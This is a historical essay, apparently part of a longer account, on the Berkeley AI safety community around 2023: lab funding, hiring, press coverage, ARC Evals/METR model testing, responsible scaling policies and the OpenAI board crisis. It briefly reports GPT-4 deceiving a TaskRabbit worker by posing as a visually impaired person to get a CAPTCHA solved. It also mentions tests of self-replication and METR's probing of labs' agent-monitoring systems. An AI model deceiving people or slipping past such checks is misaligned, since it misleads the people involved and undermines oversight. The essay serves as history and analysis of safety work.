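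The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike complained that safety had come second to products and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI had never explained how it would measure the 20%, so outsiders could not have checked whether it kept the promise.

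Late in the year, the labs also offered some money to outside researchers. On October 25 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed, announced a fund of about $10 million, mainly for better ways to test models. Some of the money came from philanthropists, including Tallinn. On December 14 OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants, open to university labs, nonprofits, individual researchers and students.

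Together the two funds were worth about a quarter of what the three main charitable funders gave in 2023. But almost all of the Fast Grants money went out in 2024, along with about $3 million from the Forum's fund, so neither fund did much for people who were short of money that summer. In 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit also gave $333,333 to CAIS, a local nonprofit, according to Grantable.

### Who the labs hired

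OpenAI grew from about 375 employees in January 2023 to about 770 in November. It added roughly 400 people, as many as worked in the entire AI safety field according to the September 2022 estimate, but most of the new employees did not work on safety.

McAleese's mid-2023 headcount of 1,268 for OpenAI is much too high. He took it from LinkedIn, where anyone can claim to work at a company. His figure for Anthropic, 164, also came from LinkedIn and could be wrong for the same reason.

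Pay probably explains less of why people at well-funded nonprofits were drawn to the labs than one might expect. McAleese guessed that the median salary was $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic, while the five best-paid technical staff at Redwood earned between about $210,000 and $385,000 in 2022. The labs could also offer shares. But the choice was very different for a researcher whose alternative was a typical LTFF grant of $25,000, which was also less secure than a job.

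Several people moved from Berkeley research groups to Anthropic. Evan Hubinger was at MIRI when he mentored MATS scholars in summer 2022, and at Anthropic by the following winter. Johannes Treutlein, one of his scholars that summer, started a PhD at CHAI and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Fabien Roger left Redwood in July 2024 and joined Anthropic. Only Hubinger's move happened near 2023, and it may have been unrelated to ChatGPT.

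MATS publishes short career histories of former scholars, and six are clearly about people from the cohorts between summer 2022 and winter 2023–24. Two of the six, Treutlein and a summer 2023 scholar who joined as a research scientist, now work at Anthropic. Three started organizations (Apollo Research, Timaeus and the Center for AI Policy), and one went to the British government's AI Security Institute. The founder of the Center for AI Policy had previously worked at MIRI and has since moved to another nonprofit.

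Six people are too few to estimate a reliable share, especially when MATS picked them to attract applicants. Someone who ran out of grant money and went back to an ordinary software job would be unlikely to appear among them. Constellation's 80% figure for Astra fellows working in AI safety includes safety jobs at both labs and nonprofits, so it can't show which side gained.

It is also hard to know what difference a program made. The scholar who joined Anthropic credits MATS with speeding up her entry into the field, and a founder of Apollo wrote that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". That is believable, since Apollo's founders met there. The case is weaker for someone who took a job at a lab, because labs were hiring quickly in 2023 and many of that summer's MATS scholars might have gone to a tech company anyway.

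## Press attention and relations with the labs: what reporters and participants recorded

On March 29, 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, *TIME* published an essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Future of Life Institute had just asked for a six-month pause, and Yudkowsky argued that this was not enough. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but he thought the first serious failure with an AI far smarter than people would kill everyone. He wanted governments to stop large training runs worldwide, even at some risk of nuclear war.

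Most of this was familiar to LessWrong readers, but it was less welcome in Berkeley's offices than an outsider might guess. In October 2022, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone had written that people in EA and alignment had a very hard time even considering plans to slow AI down. His essay records the view of one influential person and is poor evidence of what the local community believed.

On May 30, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The idea came from David Krueger, a Cambridge professor, according to CNN (2023). CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton also signed, in the same month that he left Google to speak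 freely about the risks. None of Meta's leaders had signed. CAIS verified signatures by email or personal contact.

The CAIS statement didn't mention a pause or a law, so the three lab heads could sign it and keep training larger models. Still, CAIS had only about ten researchers, and getting those three signatures made the risk of extinction much harder to dismiss as a Berkeley obsession.

Critics often said that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms and misinformation. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, replied that societies can manage several risks at once and that ignoring present harms would be reckless too. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much of their limited time legislators should give each risk.

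Other criticism concerned money. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) warned that some of the world's richest men might be deciding humanity's fate. It cited the Google co-founder Larry Page, who is worth about $120 billion and reportedly called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist". The article was criticizing the AI race, but the safety nonprofits also depended on a few wealthy donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn paid for much of the independent research, and both had also invested in Anthropic. In the nonprofits' defense, they had few other donors to turn to, and public donations to the LTFF's appeal that summer would not have paid for one year of the old Lightcone Offices.

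### Two reporters with different access

Anthropic let Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* spend weeks inside the company for an article that came out in July. He found employees more eager to talk about their fear of AI than about its benefits. The fear was probably sincere, since many of the staff came from a movement that had worried about AI for years, but a reputation for worrying was also useful to a company that sold itself as the careful lab.

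Andrew Marantz went to social gatherings in Berkeley for *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, which the *New Yorker* published in March 2024. One of his hosts was Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts, a former tenant of the Lightcone Offices. Marantz could record how people talked among friends, which no organization's progress report would include. But a reporter who meets people at parties will hear more from the sociable ones, and some of his reporting dates from after 2023. The Center for AI Safety links to the article from its website.

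### What ARC Evals was able to test

The labs let ARC Evals, ARC's testing team in Berkeley, use GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, which reporters couldn't do. The team, led by Beth Barnes, wanted to know whether a model running without supervision could get money and computing power and use them to make more copies of itself.

Giving What We Can, a group that encourages charitable donations, said the models could not manage even fairly basic steps toward this. But some of their abilities were unsettling. In the best-known example, GPT-4 pretended to be a person with poor eyesight and persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out.

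The result was weaker evidence of safety than it might seem. OpenAI let the team use several early versions of GPT-4, but not the final one, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. The team also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task). A model may fail at a task only because nobody has trained it for that task, and someone who later stole or copied the model could do that training. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge these risks.

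ARC described its work as practice in running tests for dangerous abilities, and did not think the tests yet gave convincing evidence about them. Outsiders had little other information about GPT-4. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition as well as safety.

The labs set the terms of ARC Evals' access, which no formal agreement guaranteed. They also gave the group computing credits for its research. Many people still came to think of it as an auditor, and in 2024 it had to explain that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

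Some readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong also doubted that the group was independent. Open Philanthropy had funded ARC, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was to elect most of the company's board within four years. Anthropic designed the trust so that its members would have no financial interest in the company, which rules out one conflict of interest, but friendship and a shared funder can also make people reluctant to publish bad news.

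ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on December 4 it became a separate nonprofit called METR. METR now had its own management but still needed the labs' permission to test unreleased models.

METR now has much more money and access. In August 2026, it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Contact with METR can still be sensitive inside a lab. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. One of them said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

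### Promises to stop

ARC Evals also helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy. In such a policy, a lab states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions releasing or training stronger models would be too dangerous until those protections improve. The idea might appeal to people who wanted a moratorium, because it includes a point at which a lab has to stop. A lab that thought the danger was far off could also accept it, because it would not have to stop yet.

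Anthropic (2023) published its first responsible scaling policy on September 19, the same day that ARC Evals announced its separation. The policy covered catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that would not have happened without an AI model. It addressed both people misusing a model, for example to make a bioweapon, and models causing destruction on their own. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company would stop scaling, delay release or both if its models improved faster than its ability to take the required precautions.

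Because Anthropic had adopted the policy unilaterally, it could also change it without anyone else's agreement. One LessWrong reader complained that the labs were uniting behind voluntary commitments that let their own leaders decide whether the safeguards were good enough. ARC Evals had partly conceded the point from the start. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, the group wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

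The safety policies spread, and by February 2025 METR could list them from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. When a visitor asked members of Constellation what had changed since September 2023, one said that many more people, particularly at labs and government institutes, were trying to make models' safeguards harder to get around. The member attributed this partly to the companies' commitments.

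But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued in its new policy that a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, and it replaced some hard commitments with goals that it would grade itself on in public. In November 2026 CAIS arranged a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited Anthropic's decision to drop the commitments. Amodei had signed CAIS's earlier statement three and a half years before.

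### Why Lightcone's leaders wanted more distance

Habryka had similarly come to distrust Anthropic in January 2023, when Lightcone decided to close its offices. As he understood it, Anthropic planned to build powerful models, have a say when AI became really dangerous, and then behave better than the others. He didn't think the plan was doomed, but it depended on trusting the company's leaders. He wrote that he was only slightly better at judging the moral character of Anthropic's leaders than that of FTX's. Without that trust, he argued, the community was just adding another company to an arms race.

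He also thought FTX was less of an exception than people wanted to believe. He saw the same habits elsewhere in the network, such as being loose with the truth and a willingness to push ahead with plans because the expected results looked good. He thought people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, the movement had helped create the companies most likely to cause the catastrophe it wanted to prevent. He was unsure how large the effect was, and saw only about a 3% chance that the community had brought powerful AI forward by more than a decade.

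Habryka had made other parts of his case before ChatGPT and the FTX collapse. In his October 2022 note, he criticized reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano and others had developed it with safety in mind. Habryka expected it to make unsafe systems look safe and to lead to products that would bring a lot of money into AI. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which came out the next month. The investment he had predicted followed, although labs might well have found another way to make a popular chatbot.

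Habryka also complained in the note about Berkeley itself. He suspected that many alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the field look legitimate. Influential people had asked him to delete or moderate LessWrong posts, including some about OpenAI not taking alignment seriously, without first trying to answer them. He thought that giving in to social pressure to keep interesting but awkward people out of the offices had probably been a terrible mistake.

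Ben Pace, who worked with him on the offices, was more worried about careerism. Before the closure he interviewed the leaders of the three main tenants and 13 other people who worked there. One told him that it was often impossible to tell whether newcomers were interested in the research or trying to work out how to get rewarded. Another person had come to the offices looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" but admitted not knowing much about Yudkowsky.

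These are good anecdotes, but they don't show how common careerism was. However, Pace came away from his interviews more hopeful about building something for the community.

### Replies, and the case for working with labs

The sharpest disagreement was about how many researchers cared mainly about looking legitimate. Habryka put essentially all of DeepMind's safety work in that category. Rohin Shah, who worked on safety there, called this "pretty wild". He agreed that a meaningful part of the work, especially his own, was meant to convince other AI researchers that the problem was real, and defended that as worth doing. But his colleagues also worked on ways to supervise stronger models, find out what models know and understand their inner workings. Habryka answered that he had got his impression from conversations with Shah, which surprised Shah.

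Some of this was a misunderstanding. Shah was defending efforts to persuade skeptical colleagues that a danger exists, which is different from doing research just to look respectable. Another reader guessed that only 10% to 20% of the field fit Habryka's description. A third pointed out that Habryka may have been counting more people, such as Anthropic staff who worked on making models more capable.

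Pace had listed MIRI among the projects with good values that the network had failed to support. A former Oxford philosopher objected that if the rationalist community's greatest effect had been to speed up AI, as Pace and Habryka feared, then by their own reasoning MIRI and its allies had done harm too. The objection is fair, and Habryka had already admitted that his own work might have been bad for the world.

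Closing the offices was also a weak way to act on these doubts. One reader understood that the organizations there had raised money for a new office within weeks, from the same funders Lightcone relied on. A researcher at the Lightcone Offices during the summer MATS program reported learning more than three times as fast there as before, when nobody nearby worked on alignment.

The main argument for staying close to the labs was access. Some dangerous behavior might appear only in the strongest models, which independent researchers could not afford to train. The labs would also make decisions about safety whether or not outsiders approved, so it seemed better to have informed people involved.

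Later events have strengthened that argument. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. That October, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee also found new weaknesses. Nobody could have done this work without inside access. But access gave the researchers information without any power to make a lab stop, and Habryka's worry about trust was about that power.

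### Going to the public instead

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it now ranked policy and public communications above technical alignment research, because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had given MIRI an audience for its pessimism, which predated them. It had written in 2020 that its main line of research since 2017 had largely failed.

In September 2023 Holly Elmore led a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office, one of the city's first protests over the risks of advanced AI. Meta let people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. The protesters objected that a company can't take a model back after that, even if it turns out to be dangerous. A responsible scaling policy would be of limited use in such a case, because delaying the next model doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

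Meta was also a comfortable target. Its leaders had not signed the CAIS statement, and it had fewer ties to the Berkeley offices than Anthropic or OpenAI, where protesters would have faced friends and former colleagues.

### After the OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, which had reassured some people who worried about safety. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees, nearly the whole company, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he soon returned. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors with ties to effective altruism, left the board.

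Many people saw Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI as a failed attempt by effective altruists to slow the company down. The board said it dismissed him because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, denied that the board had removed him over a specific disagreement about safety. The association still hurt effective altruists, who had spent the past year trying to repair their reputation after FTX collapsed.

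Local researchers learned that a board's legal powers were of little use if the staff could leave. Anthropic's trust had a similar weakness, since it could choose directors but could not make engineers or investors stay. According to Fortune (2026), disputes over safety continued inside OpenAI until Ilya Sutskever, who had been on the board that dismissed Altman, resigned in May 2024.

Relations with outside researchers did not break down, though. METR separated from ARC as planned less than three weeks after the dismissal. Ten days later OpenAI announced its Fast Grants, which some independent researchers could apply for.
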